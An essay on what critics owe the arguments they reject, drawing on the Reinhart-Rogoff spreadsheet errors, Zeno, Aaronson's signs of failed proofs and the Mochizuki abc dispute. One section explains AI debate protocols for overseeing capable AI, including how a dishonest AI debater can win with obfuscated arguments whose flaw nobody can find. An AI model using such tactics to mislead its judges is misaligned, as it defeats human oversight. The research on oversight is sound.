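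These objections aren't equally strong. The formula that stops five rows early is clearly a mistake, and Reinhart and Rogoff admitted it. The weighting is a matter of judgement. Herndon and his colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year in another, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next. This concession doesn't weaken their case much, since with equal weights and all the data included, average growth when debt is above 90% of GDP is still 1.9%.

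Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always put more emphasis on the median. Their published medians fell from 2.9% to 1.6% as debt passed 90%. In their corrected version, which keeps equal weights, the median falls only to 2.5%.

Part of the original claim still holds. In the corrected figures, average growth is about one percentage point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than when it is just below, although there is no sudden drop at that level. Herndon and his colleagues deliberately set aside what may be the most important objection, that recessions cause high debt by reducing tax revenue and raising public spending. This objection would undermine the use of the figures to argue for cutting debt even if the spreadsheet had contained no errors.

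### Does specificity reward nitpicking?

A standard that favours specific objections seems to favour pedants. It is much easier to find a wrong digit in a long paper than to show that its main idea is mistaken, and a critic who reports a misprint meets the standard by identifying exactly what is wrong and where. The Reinhart and Rogoff affair partly supports this complaint, because the best-remembered fault was the easiest to explain but accounted for only about an eighth of the total error.

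Critics can avoid pedantry by checking whether an error materially changes the result. Someone who had found only New Zealand's copying error would have had to report that it changed the result by 0.1 points, and Reinhart and Rogoff could have thanked him and corrected it. Lewis handled small errors well. He noticed that the ocean paper gave two different uncertainties for the same trend, said that one was probably a typing mistake, and moved on to the error that mattered.

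When a critic has several small objections to the same calculation, though, somebody should also run it with all the corrections made at once. The excluded years and the equal weights each changed the average by 0.3 points, and someone who checked them separately might have dismissed both, but together they changed it by 1.9 points.

A small error can also be a sign of carelessness. If a formula leaves out a quarter of the countries and nobody notices for three years, readers may reasonably wonder what else nobody checked. But that is a separate objection, about the reliability of the whole spreadsheet, and the critic should make it openly. The authors can answer it by sharing the file, which they may need to do anyway, because critics often can't tell how much an error matters without the data and code.

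## Rejecting an argument without finding the faulty step

Lewis and Herndon could both say exactly which figures they objected to. A strict version of the standard would make this a duty: if you can't say which step of an argument is wrong, you must accept its conclusion. That version is false, and the best-known counterexample is about 2,400 years old. Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that nothing moves. One of his arguments goes roughly like this:

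1. To cross a room, a runner has to reach the halfway point, then the halfway point of what is left, and so on without end.
2. So she has to complete infinitely many journeys.
3. Nobody can complete infinitely many journeys.
4. So nobody can cross a room.

The usual modern answer is that the third line is false. If the runner crosses the first half of the room in one second and keeps up her speed, the later stretches take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, and the whole crossing takes two seconds. But mathematicians had no rigorous theory of infinite sums until the nineteenth century, so under the strict standard, nearly everyone between Zeno and then should have stopped believing in motion. Some philosophers still doubt that the sum answers everything Zeno was asking.

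They had good reason not to, because they could see people crossing rooms. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the same kind of reply to sceptics about the external world, most famously by holding up his hands in a lecture in 1939. He was more certain that he had hands than that the sceptic's premises were true, so he concluded that at least one premise was false. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, uses the philosopher David Lewis's term "Moorean fact" for something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it.

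Moore's reply uses the sceptic's own logic. A valid argument shows that nobody can consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion, but it doesn't show whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects cases in which one person accepts a surprising conclusion because of the premises and another rejects a premise because of the conclusion.

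Gwern also quotes Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which separates countering an argument from invalidating it (showing which step fails), much as Pollock separated rebutting from undercutting. In Drescher's terms, Moore countered the sceptic's argument without invalidating it. Drescher compares a paradox to a table of numbers that gives one total when you add up the rows and another when you add up the columns. You can tell from the mismatch that somebody has made a mistake, but not where.

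A critic who rejects a valid argument without finding the faulty step is still committed to doubting its premises, because the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. If he thinks the conclusion has a 1% chance of being true, his doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99%. With three premises, he must think at least one has a 33% chance or more of being false, and he should remember that the next time he relies on that premise. With 100 premises, he need only doubt each one by about 1%.

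### A hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and mistakes in different steps are independent. The probability that all the steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A reader who goes through the argument line by line would find nothing suspicious, but would still be right to think it probably contains a mistake.

A reader can have good reason to reject an argument without being able to say which step is wrong. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, and he gives each an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is then about 63%. If he learns for certain that there is an error, the probability that any particular step is wrong rises only from 1% to 0.01/0.63, or about 1.6%. If the proponent insists that he name the faulty step, his best guess will be wrong about 98% of the time.

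The figure of 0.37 depends on mistakes being independent. Mistakes often cluster in the work of careless authors, which leaves more arguments with none, so the chance of a flawless argument is then higher than 0.37. It can't be higher than 0.99 if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that the conclusion is true is a different quantity, because a faulty proof can have a true conclusion, as in the inner triangle example for Euler's formula, and there may be other evidence for it.

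The calculation applies to the critic's arguments too. Gwern points out in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* that when people accept a proof that something is impossible and are left with only an improbable explanation, a mistake in the proof is often more likely than that explanation.

### Arguments that prove too much

A critic can sometimes show that an argument must be wrong somewhere by using it to prove something false. *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (Aaronson, 2008) gives an example from computer science. The problem 3SAT is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each involving three variables. 2SAT is the same problem with two variables in each condition. Computers can solve 2SAT quickly, but most experts think the time needed for 3SAT grows exponentially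 with the number of variables. A proof of this would settle whether P equals NP (roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check).

According to one of Aaronson's readers, who had reviewed papers claiming to prove P ≠ NP, the typical paper eventually claims that there are exponentially many possible solutions and that ruling out each one takes some time. That is equally true of 2SAT. With 100 variables, 2SAT has 2^100 possible assignments, or about 10^30, yet a computer can solve it by checking only a tiny fraction of them. So the argument is wrong, and a reviewer can know this before finding the bad step.

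One author answered this objection by saying that his lemma didn't apply to 2SAT, because a fast algorithm for 2SAT exists. That only restates the problem. He needed a step in the proof that used some property of 3SAT that 2SAT lacks.

The objection therefore helps the author look for the faulty step, even though it doesn't name it. The author can check whether each step still holds after replacing 3 with 2. Unlike a global counterexample such as the picture frame, the objection leaves open whether the theorem is true.

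Critics can also reject an argument because it contradicts a known impossibility result. Aaronson once spent four months proving a lower bound on the time any quantum computer would need to solve a certain problem, and later rejected one or two papers without reading them because they claimed to beat that bound.

### Base rates for breakthroughs

Aaronson wrote his list because people kept asking him about a paper that claimed a fast method for checking whether two networks have the same structure. He hadn't read it, and said it somehow didn't seem plausible enough to spend time on. Three commenters thought it looked good, and then the author withdrew the claim. The mathematician László Babai had put everything else aside to study the paper, and one commenter credited him with finding the flaw. Aaronson's disbelief was correct, but the author needed Babai's work to learn what was wrong with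 the argument.

The list is meant to help readers decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some signs are half jokes, such as not using the typesetting program TeX. Another is that the methods seem too weak for the problem, which he calls the hardest sign to apply but decisive in many cases. He compares this to a friend in Boston who blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and says that you are now in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs and can't immediately prove him wrong, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

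An expert's failure to find a mistake after skimming a paper says little about whether the paper is right, but the same failure by several experts who have studied it closely is strong evidence that it is. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 claimed solutions to famous problems is right, and that an expert who skims a wrong one for ten minutes misses the flaw 20% of the time. If she finds nothing, the probability that the paper is right rises from 1% to about 5%. If she studies it for a month and would miss a flaw only 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 17%. If three experts each study it for a month and find nothing, and their oversights are independent, it rises to nearly 99%.

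Aaronson admits that a paper can show several of the signs and still be right. One of his readers thought a celebrated 2002 paper, which gave the first fast and fully reliable test for prime numbers, showed three of them. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in it, so two people can apply the same list to the same paper and get different answers.

An outsider may be unable to judge the arguments. In a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were about as convincing and contradicted one another. He reasons that if false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, sounding good is no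 evidence that an argument is true, and he should go on believing what he believed before.

That reasoning is sound, but Alexander goes further and says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right. This doesn't follow, because if the argument gives him no evidence, the probability he assigns to its conclusion should stay where it was, presumably above zero. He limits the policy to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and he grants that only people who never adopt it can discover that something basic is wrong.

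### When neither side can find the error

Researchers studying how people could supervise very capable AI systems have worked on a formal version of this problem. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a human judge. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent picks one to challenge as false. The defender then splits that one, and the process repeats until the judge can check what is left. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument, but the method relies on the opponent being able to find the false part.

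In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with people as debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this by splitting the range of possible factors in two and claiming that neither half contains one. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false. But if she could reliably tell which, she could do the same with each smaller range, and about 1,000 correct choices would lead her to a factor. Asking her to say which step is wrong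 therefore amounts to asking her to factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do in practice.

She could instead tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof that the quick test works. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains an error without showing where. Every step he checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step he checks in the dishonest one.

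Requiring critics to name the false step lets false arguments of this kind win, but letting critics win by saying that there is an error somewhere makes true arguments lose whenever they are long enough. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking her proof. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where they saw no such difference. They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would reveal a failure, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

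### Letting the critic give probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the proponent, or prover, still splits her claim into sub-claims, but the critic, or estimator, gives them probabilities instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then has to choose a sub-claim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

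She then splits that sub-claim, and he gives new probabilities. She scores points if these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the reverse. More points are at stake each round, and in the final round human judgement replaces the critic's probabilities.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. One claim is false, but neither side knows which, so the critic gives each claim a probability of 99%. Assume for simplicity that the judge could settle any one of them. If the prover picks a claim and says that 99% is too low, then 99 times in 100 she is right and gains 0.01, and once in 100 she is wrong and loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing. The critic has not located the error, but the prover now has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

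The method also lets a dishonest critic reject a correct argument. Suppose that all 100 sub-claims are true and that the conclusion needs every one of them. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that it could be any of them. He again gives each sub-claim a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low, but if exactly one is false, the conclusion is certainly false. The honest prover can gain very little by correcting any single probability.

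Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing. If 100 sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. If a conclusion needs the support of only a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

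The honest prover must also be able to answer every sub-claim herself. If her only arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a dishonest prover. The theorem shows that the critic has a strategy that limits a dishonest prover's winnings on average over many questions, without vastly more computation than she uses. The proof doesn't show how to find this strategy, since the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. The computation needed also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, so that number has to stay small, and my 100 ranges would take several rounds.

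Correcting the theorem itself required a specific objection. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others, and this caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found the error and repaired it by using the probability of each sub-claim taken alone.

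### Objecting to how much depends on each step

Four of the six co-authors later changed the debate again in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives the critic a different way to object. After the proponent has split her claim and stated her answers, the critic can either pick a sub-claim and continue, or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims. If he shows this, the proponent loses.

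Their main example is a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. The table compares a chain of 100 steps with two versions of this claim.

| What the proponent claims | False sub-claims needed for a false conclusion | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support it | At least 17 of the 66 | At least 26% |
| 50 of the 99 papers support it | At least 1 of the 50 | At least 2% |
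| All 100 steps are correct | At least 1 of the 100 | At least 1% |

In the first case the critic doesn't need to know which papers are wrong. He can check a few at random, and if the conclusion is false he will probably find a bad one soon. In the other two cases he might have to check nearly everything, so he may object to the argument's structure instead.

When the proponent splits her claims repeatedly, a critic who samples in the right proportions catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. If she splits each claim into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 final claims to check. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and about 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability. Unlike the earlier result, this one holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side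 whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. So within this framework, a critic who can't find the false step in a sensitive argument can either ask for a sturdier argument or have somebody check nearly every step.

This rule would work badly in mathematics, where most proofs fail if a single step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the proof-checking language Lean to verify mathematical sub-claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Both papers are purely theoretical, with no tests on real AI systems.

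### What the critic may claim

A critic who hasn't found the faulty step may still say he doesn't believe the conclusion, as long as he gives a reason. He might have evidence against it, as Moore did, or a false result that the same argument would prove. He might also point out that the argument has 100 steps and that nobody has checked each one to better than 99% confidence. The proponent can respond by questioning his evidence, looking for the step where her case differs from the false one, or finding support that doesn't depend on every step.

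Someone who rejects an argument without finding the faulty step can't claim to have shown what is wrong with it, and can't reasonably expect the person who made it to repair a step no one has identified. He also shouldn't tell other people they needn't read it. In 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P doesn't equal NP, critics objected that his general approach couldn't separate hard problems from much easier ones. According to *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), Neil Immerman independently found critical flaws in one part of the proof. The general objection was a good reason to disbelieve the result, and Immerman's gave Deolalikar a specific part to fix or abandon.

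When Norbert Blum announced another such proof in 2017, Aaronson said he would bet $200,000 that it wouldn't survive, and that if nobody refuted it, people could come back and call him "a closed-minded fool" (Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*). This was a clear prediction, and Aaronson stood to lose if it was wrong, but it didn't help Blum find the error. Blum withdrew the proof within weeks.

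### Does this license dogmatism?

If people can reject an argument because they dislike its conclusion, they never have to change their minds. Gwern calls this the danger of Moore's reply, and quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel on Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga compares a Christian's faith to the memory of a man who knows he is innocent although all the public evidence is against him. Nagel objects that people who read the Bible's chronology literally could use the same reasoning to treat all the evidence against it as misleading.

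Philosophers also disagree about how widely Moore's reply applies. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* rejects Kelly's view that we should keep our judgements about particular cases when they conflict with general principles. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) argues that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails.

Timothy Gowers, quoted by Gwern, compares two mathematical arguments that show why a sense of absurdity shouldn't be trusted. If √2 were a fraction, some whole number would be both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that √2 isn't a fraction. If −1 had a square root, it would be neither positive, negative nor zero, but mathematicians accepted this strange new number. They could do so because they only had to give up the assumption that every number is positive, negative or zero, and what remained was consistent and extremely useful. No similar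 change would let a whole number be both even and odd.

So the strength of a critic's disbelief should depend on where it comes from. We can reject Zeno's argument against motion because anyone can check that people cross rooms. A feeling that a conclusion is ridiculous is much weaker evidence, particularly in a subject where the critic has little experience. He should also give a reason that could stop applying. If he relies on the 100-step calculation, and reviewers then check each step until it is 99.99% likely to be right, the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 99%. He then has to drop his objection or find another reason for it.

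Albert Einstein was a very good critic, but he trusted his intuition too much when he objected to quantum mechanics. In 1935 he and two colleagues argued that the theory must be incomplete, because otherwise a measurement in one place would immediately affect a particle far away. He found that consequence unacceptable, though he couldn't say what the theory had left out. In 1964 John Bell worked out how experiments could test the matter, and the results since the 1970s have gone against Einstein. His objection was still useful to physicists because he had said exactly which consequence he couldn't accept.

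## How well a critic must understand the theory

Einstein knew quantum mechanics well, so physicists couldn't dismiss his objection by telling him to learn the subject. Many critics get that reply, and some deserve it. For example, someone who rejects evolution because there are still monkeys is attacking a claim biologists don't make, since in evolutionary theory humans and monkeys share ancestors.

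Critics therefore have a duty to understand only the part of a theory they object to and whatever else they need to make sense of it. The critic who told the forecaster that T was 5 had to know what T stands for and how she had measured it. He didn't have to know how the virus enters a cell or how to build a model. It is harder to say who should judge whether a critic has understood enough.

### Restating the other side's view

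In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives four rules for critics, which he credits to Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who studied conflict:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points you agree on, especially any that most people would dispute.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
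4. Only then criticize.

The first rule tests whether the critic has understood. The next two mostly keep the conversation friendly, though a list of agreed points can also show how little is left to argue about. Rapoport's own book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) suggests working out the conditions under which the other side would be right, which is more useful to scientists. The forecaster's critic could say that her doubling time is correct if tests were finding a steady share of infections. She would then know that he had understood her, and she would also know what to check.

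The first rule lets the proponent decide whether the critic has passed, so a proponent who doesn't want criticism can keep the critic from ever reaching the fourth rule by answering every restatement with "that isn't what I mean".

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test whether critics understand a view without leaving the decision to the person they criticize. Paul Krugman had said that liberal economists could explain conservative arguments but that conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation.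 Voters who couldn't tell the difference would pick the impostor about one time in six.

A critic who passes has shown that he knows what the other side says. He could still be wrong to reject their view, and he might pass by repeating slogans if that is what their typical supporters do. A critic of a scientific theory should also learn the best argument for it, which its typical supporters may not know.

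### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise. People with interactional expertise can't do the work, but they have talked so long with those who do that they can discuss it like insiders.

The best example was Collins himself. He had been following physicists who search for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space) since 1972, without doing any of their physics. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered them. In one question, the first physicist described a theory in which the waves make a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape, and asked whether a laser detector could measure the effect. Nine researchers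 in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

This test was small, and the nine judges couldn't ask follow-up questions, but it suggests that someone can understand a field well enough to discuss its technical problems without being able to contribute to it. In related games, colour-blind people, having heard others talk about colour all their lives, could usually pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch couldn't pass as people who have it.

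Collins thinks people pick up this kind of understanding from conversation and can't get it from journals alone. He points to a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed evidence of gravitational waves. An outsider who found it in a library could not have known that the specialists ignored it. Critics who work only from published papers risk refuting something that no one in the field believes.

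But it would be unreasonable to ask every critic for thirty years of conversation. Nic Lewis, an outsider, needed only the ocean-warming paper's published data and an understanding of how errors add up to check it.

### The emperor's boots

When Richard Dawkins published *The God Delusion* in 2006, reviewers complained that he knew too little theology. The biologist P. Z. Myers answered with a parody called "the courtier's reply". In it, a courtier defends the naked emperor by protesting that his critic hasn't read the learned works on the leather of the emperor's boots and the feathers in his hat. Myers meant that nobody needs to study the emperor's wardrobe to see that he is naked.

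It seems right that a critic with a good objection to a theory's foundation doesn't have to master everything that other people have built on it. A sceptic of astrology, for example, doesn't have to learn how to cast a horoscope before asking whether the planets affect anyone's character.

Myers's parody doesn't show that Dawkins had met his own duty as a critic, though. Some theology assumes that God exists, but some consists of arguments for that belief, and a critic of the belief has to understand those arguments. People can also misuse the parody. A creationist might say that he needn't study genetics because he rejects the basic premises of evolution, but inherited variation is one of those premises.

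A proponent who thinks the critic has missed something can say where to find it. If page 40 of a treatise answers his objection, she can cite that page, and he then ought to read it. Telling him "you haven't read enough" is as unhelpful as telling her "prove it", because he can't tell what to look for.

### Making a theory checkable

Proponents have a matching duty to put the theory in a form that a competent critic can check. This usually means defining the terms, writing out the disputed steps and working through a small example. A proponent who hasn't done this can't fairly complain that critics misunderstand the theory.

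Sometimes a proponent publishes everything and it is still too much for anyone to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on it and then reported that they were 99% sure it was right. None of them had found an error, and Hales could have told the remaining doubters to name one. Instead, he announced in 2003 that he would have a computer check every step, which took until 2014.

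### The abc conjecture

It is much harder to say who has failed in their duty when the proponent says his critics have misread him and the critics say he has given no argument to understand. Number theorists have been in this position for years over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

The conjecture is about the equation a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical is the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c, each used once. It is usually larger than c, but for 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is only 30. A more extreme case is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343. The second number is 3^10 × 109 and the third is 23^5, so the radical is only 15,042, and c is about the radical raised to the power 1.63. The conjecture says that for any power greater than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many of these equations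 have a c larger than the radical raised to that power. A proof would settle many other questions about whole numbers.

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), put four papers on his website that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone over many years. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) gives the proof's length as 600 pages. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes its style as pages of cryptic definitions followed by brief proofs stating that the result follows from the definitions. Mochizuki declined to travel abroad to explain it. Mathematicians held workshops on the theory in 2015 and 2016, but most attendees still couldn't follow the proof.

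### Five years of doubt

In December 2017 the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote a blog post titled "The ABC conjecture has (still) not been proved". He complained that, after five years, the people who said they understood the proposed proof still couldn't explain it to other number theorists, though he didn't claim that the proof was wrong. Experts who had tried to read it kept telling him privately that long stretches of trivial material led up to a conclusion that nothing before it justified.

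Several readers added reasons for doubt that didn't depend on finding a mistake. Terence Tao thought it strange that such a large theory had no smaller consequence that anyone could use. He contrasted it with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, where experts found something new and valuable within the first few pages. Mathematicians also knew that most claimed solutions to famous problems fail.

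Peter Scholze, a number theorist at the University of Bonn, disputed in the comments the claim that no expert could point to where the proof might fail. He had been telling colleagues since shortly after the papers came out that he couldn't follow the logic past a certain figure in the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper. He had not yet said what was wrong with that part of the argument.

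Scholze and the others were entitled to withhold belief during these years, because the theory was new, nobody outside a small group had accepted it, and Mochizuki owed them a proof they could check. They weren't entitled to call the proof false, and Calegari was careful not to.

### Two copies of the same numbers

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, of Goethe University Frankfurt, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then wrote a short report, "Why abc is still a conjecture", in which they said that Corollary 3.12 had a gap so serious that small changes couldn't save the proof strategy.

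A simplified version of the theory shows what they disagree about. The version in *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) starts with two copies of the same number system. Suppose we match each whole number in the second copy with its square in the first, so that 2 goes with 4, 3 with 9 and 6 with 36. This matching preserves multiplication, since 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 9 = 36. It doesn't preserve addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 is matched with 25, while 4 + 9 = 13.

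Mochizuki uses an Nth power where this example uses a square. He measures a number's size by its logarithm, which he calls its height, so taking the Nth power multiplies the height by N. He claims that he has a procedure for describing both copies inside one common container, and that a certain height can be shown this way to be the same in both, apart from a small error.

If that is right, the rest is easy. Call the height h and the largest possible error e. Then:

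1. N × h ≤ h + e.
2. So (N − 1) × h ≤ e.
3. So h ≤ e/(N − 1).

If N = 10 and the error is at most 18, the height is at most 2. In the real proof, the height belongs to a curve constructed from a, b and c, and a bound on the height limits how large c can be compared with the radical.

Scholze and Stix object to the first line. Each copy comes with its own scale for measuring heights, and they ask what happens if one keeps track of how the scales correspond. For comparison, a table that is 2 metres long measures 20 on a tape marked in decimetres. If we convert between the units, we learn only that 20 decimetres is 2 metres, which doesn't limit the length of any table. If we forget to convert, we get "20 is about 2", and from a claim like that we could prove that there are no long tables.

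They concluded that when the scales correspond consistently, the factor N drops out and the inequality has no content. If the error e is instead large enough to hide the factor, it must be at least (N − 1) × h, and the third line then means only that h is no bigger than something at least as big as h.

### "That isn't my theory"

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated different objects as the same and had refuted a theory of their own making. He made the same objection seven years later in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025), which illustrates the alleged mistake with arithmetic. If somebody decides that 2 and 3 are the same number, then 1 + 2 = 3 implies that 1 + 3 = 3, which is absurd. The absurdity comes from merging 2 with 3, not from a flaw in addition.

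The example is correct, but it doesn't show that Scholze and Stix made this mistake. Merging 2 with 3 destroys information, but converting metres into decimetres doesn't if we write down the factor. Mathematicians treat matching copies of an object as one object all the time. To show that doing so was illegitimate here, Mochizuki would have to point to a step in the proof of Corollary 3.12 that uses a difference between the copies that the simplified version loses.

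Mochizuki fairly objects that Scholze and Stix never proved that their simplified version keeps everything the original argument needs. He notes that they only express confidence that restoring the details wouldn't change the conclusion. He has asked for a precise statement and proof of the connection between the two versions, and says they haven't answered his offers of further discussion.

The burden of proof depends on which of two claims Scholze and Stix are making. If they claim that the published proof doesn't establish Corollary 3.12, they must explain their doubt, which they have done, and Mochizuki must supply the proof. If they claim that no small change could make the strategy work, they are making a claim about every such change and should support it. Mochizuki argues that one unsuccessful version of a method doesn't rule out a successful one. That is a good answer to their claim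 about the strategy, but it doesn't help prove the corollary.

In a 2020 discussion on the blog of Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, Scholze later restated the objection without the simplification. He said that at one point in the published proof it becomes unclear whether an object stands for the original values or the enlarged ones, because the text treats it as equal to both, up to some blurring. This is a better objection because Mochizuki can't answer it by saying that his critics rewrote the theory. To answer it, he could state which values the object stands for in each line of the passage.

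The two sides at least agree on which part of the argument to examine. Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix have never disputed Theorem 3.11, the long result just before the corollary. In his 2026 report, he describes the comparison of the two kinds of values as the essential content of the theory.

### Who decides whether the critics understood?

Scholze and Stix fail the first of Rapoport's rules, because Mochizuki doesn't recognize his theory in their restatement. He says that many mathematicians, chiefly in the community around RIMS, have understood and verified IUT, and he blames the dispute on senior researchers from fairly distant fields. If mathematicians count as having understood the proof only if they accept it, then nobody can understand it and find it wrong.

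An ideological Turing test or an imitation game would have the same problem, since the judges would all come from the group that accepts the theory. A better test would use questions whose answers both sides accept. Since nobody disputes Theorem 3.11, Mochizuki's colleagues could ask Scholze and Stix what it implies in particular cases. If they answered correctly, it would be hard to argue that they hadn't understood the set-up.

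Some evidence of their competence also comes from outside the dispute. Scholze won the Fields Medal in 2018 for work in a closely related area, and Stix is a specialist in anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT grew. That is a good reason to take their objection seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right. Mochizuki points out that Fermat was also a leading mathematician of his day, and no one concludes from this that he really had a proof of his last theorem.

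Peer review didn't settle the matter either. In April 2020 a RIMS journal announced that it had accepted the papers, and they appeared in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, although the 2020 news report says the other editors told the press he had taken no part in the decision. Outsiders can normally take publication as a sign that independent experts have checked a proof. But the experts outside Kyoto who had studied this one most closely had already said publicly where they thought it failed, and the journal didn't publish a response from the referees that would let others judge.

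### A third party who blames both sides

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, says that both sides are wrong. He thinks Scholze and Stix were mistaken to treat the copies as interchangeable, because the structures involved have different versions that can be told apart. But he thinks Mochizuki never properly proved this, so the original argument is incomplete. Joshi built his own theory to supply what was missing, and in 2024 he claimed that it led to a proof of abc.

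Scholze and Mochizuki both rejected the arithmetic geometer Joshi's work. Mochizuki compares Joshi's preprints to the false text that chatbots produce, and objects that Joshi has published nothing in the two most relevant fields. The second objection is the courtier's reply again, since a list of publications doesn't show which step fails. Joshi hasn't given up. Woit's post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* links to Joshi's newer answers to common questions about the proof.

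Joshi's work makes it easier to see that the dispute has more than two possible outcomes. Scholze and Stix could have oversimplified even if Mochizuki's proof has a gap, and the abc conjecture could be true even if every argument for it fails.

In September 2025 a writer named J. D. Boyd published a long article on the dispute. He claimed that Scholze and Stix had found a contradiction in the set-up of IUT, which Mochizuki avoided only by putting different labels on the copies. Mochizuki replied that mathematicians ordinarily use such labels for different objects, and that Scholze and Stix had never claimed to find such a contradiction. If Mochizuki has described their position correctly, Boyd misunderstood the critics he was defending. Mochizuki also pointed out that Boyd had no doctorate in mathematics, but this does not strengthen his reply.

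### Asking a computer

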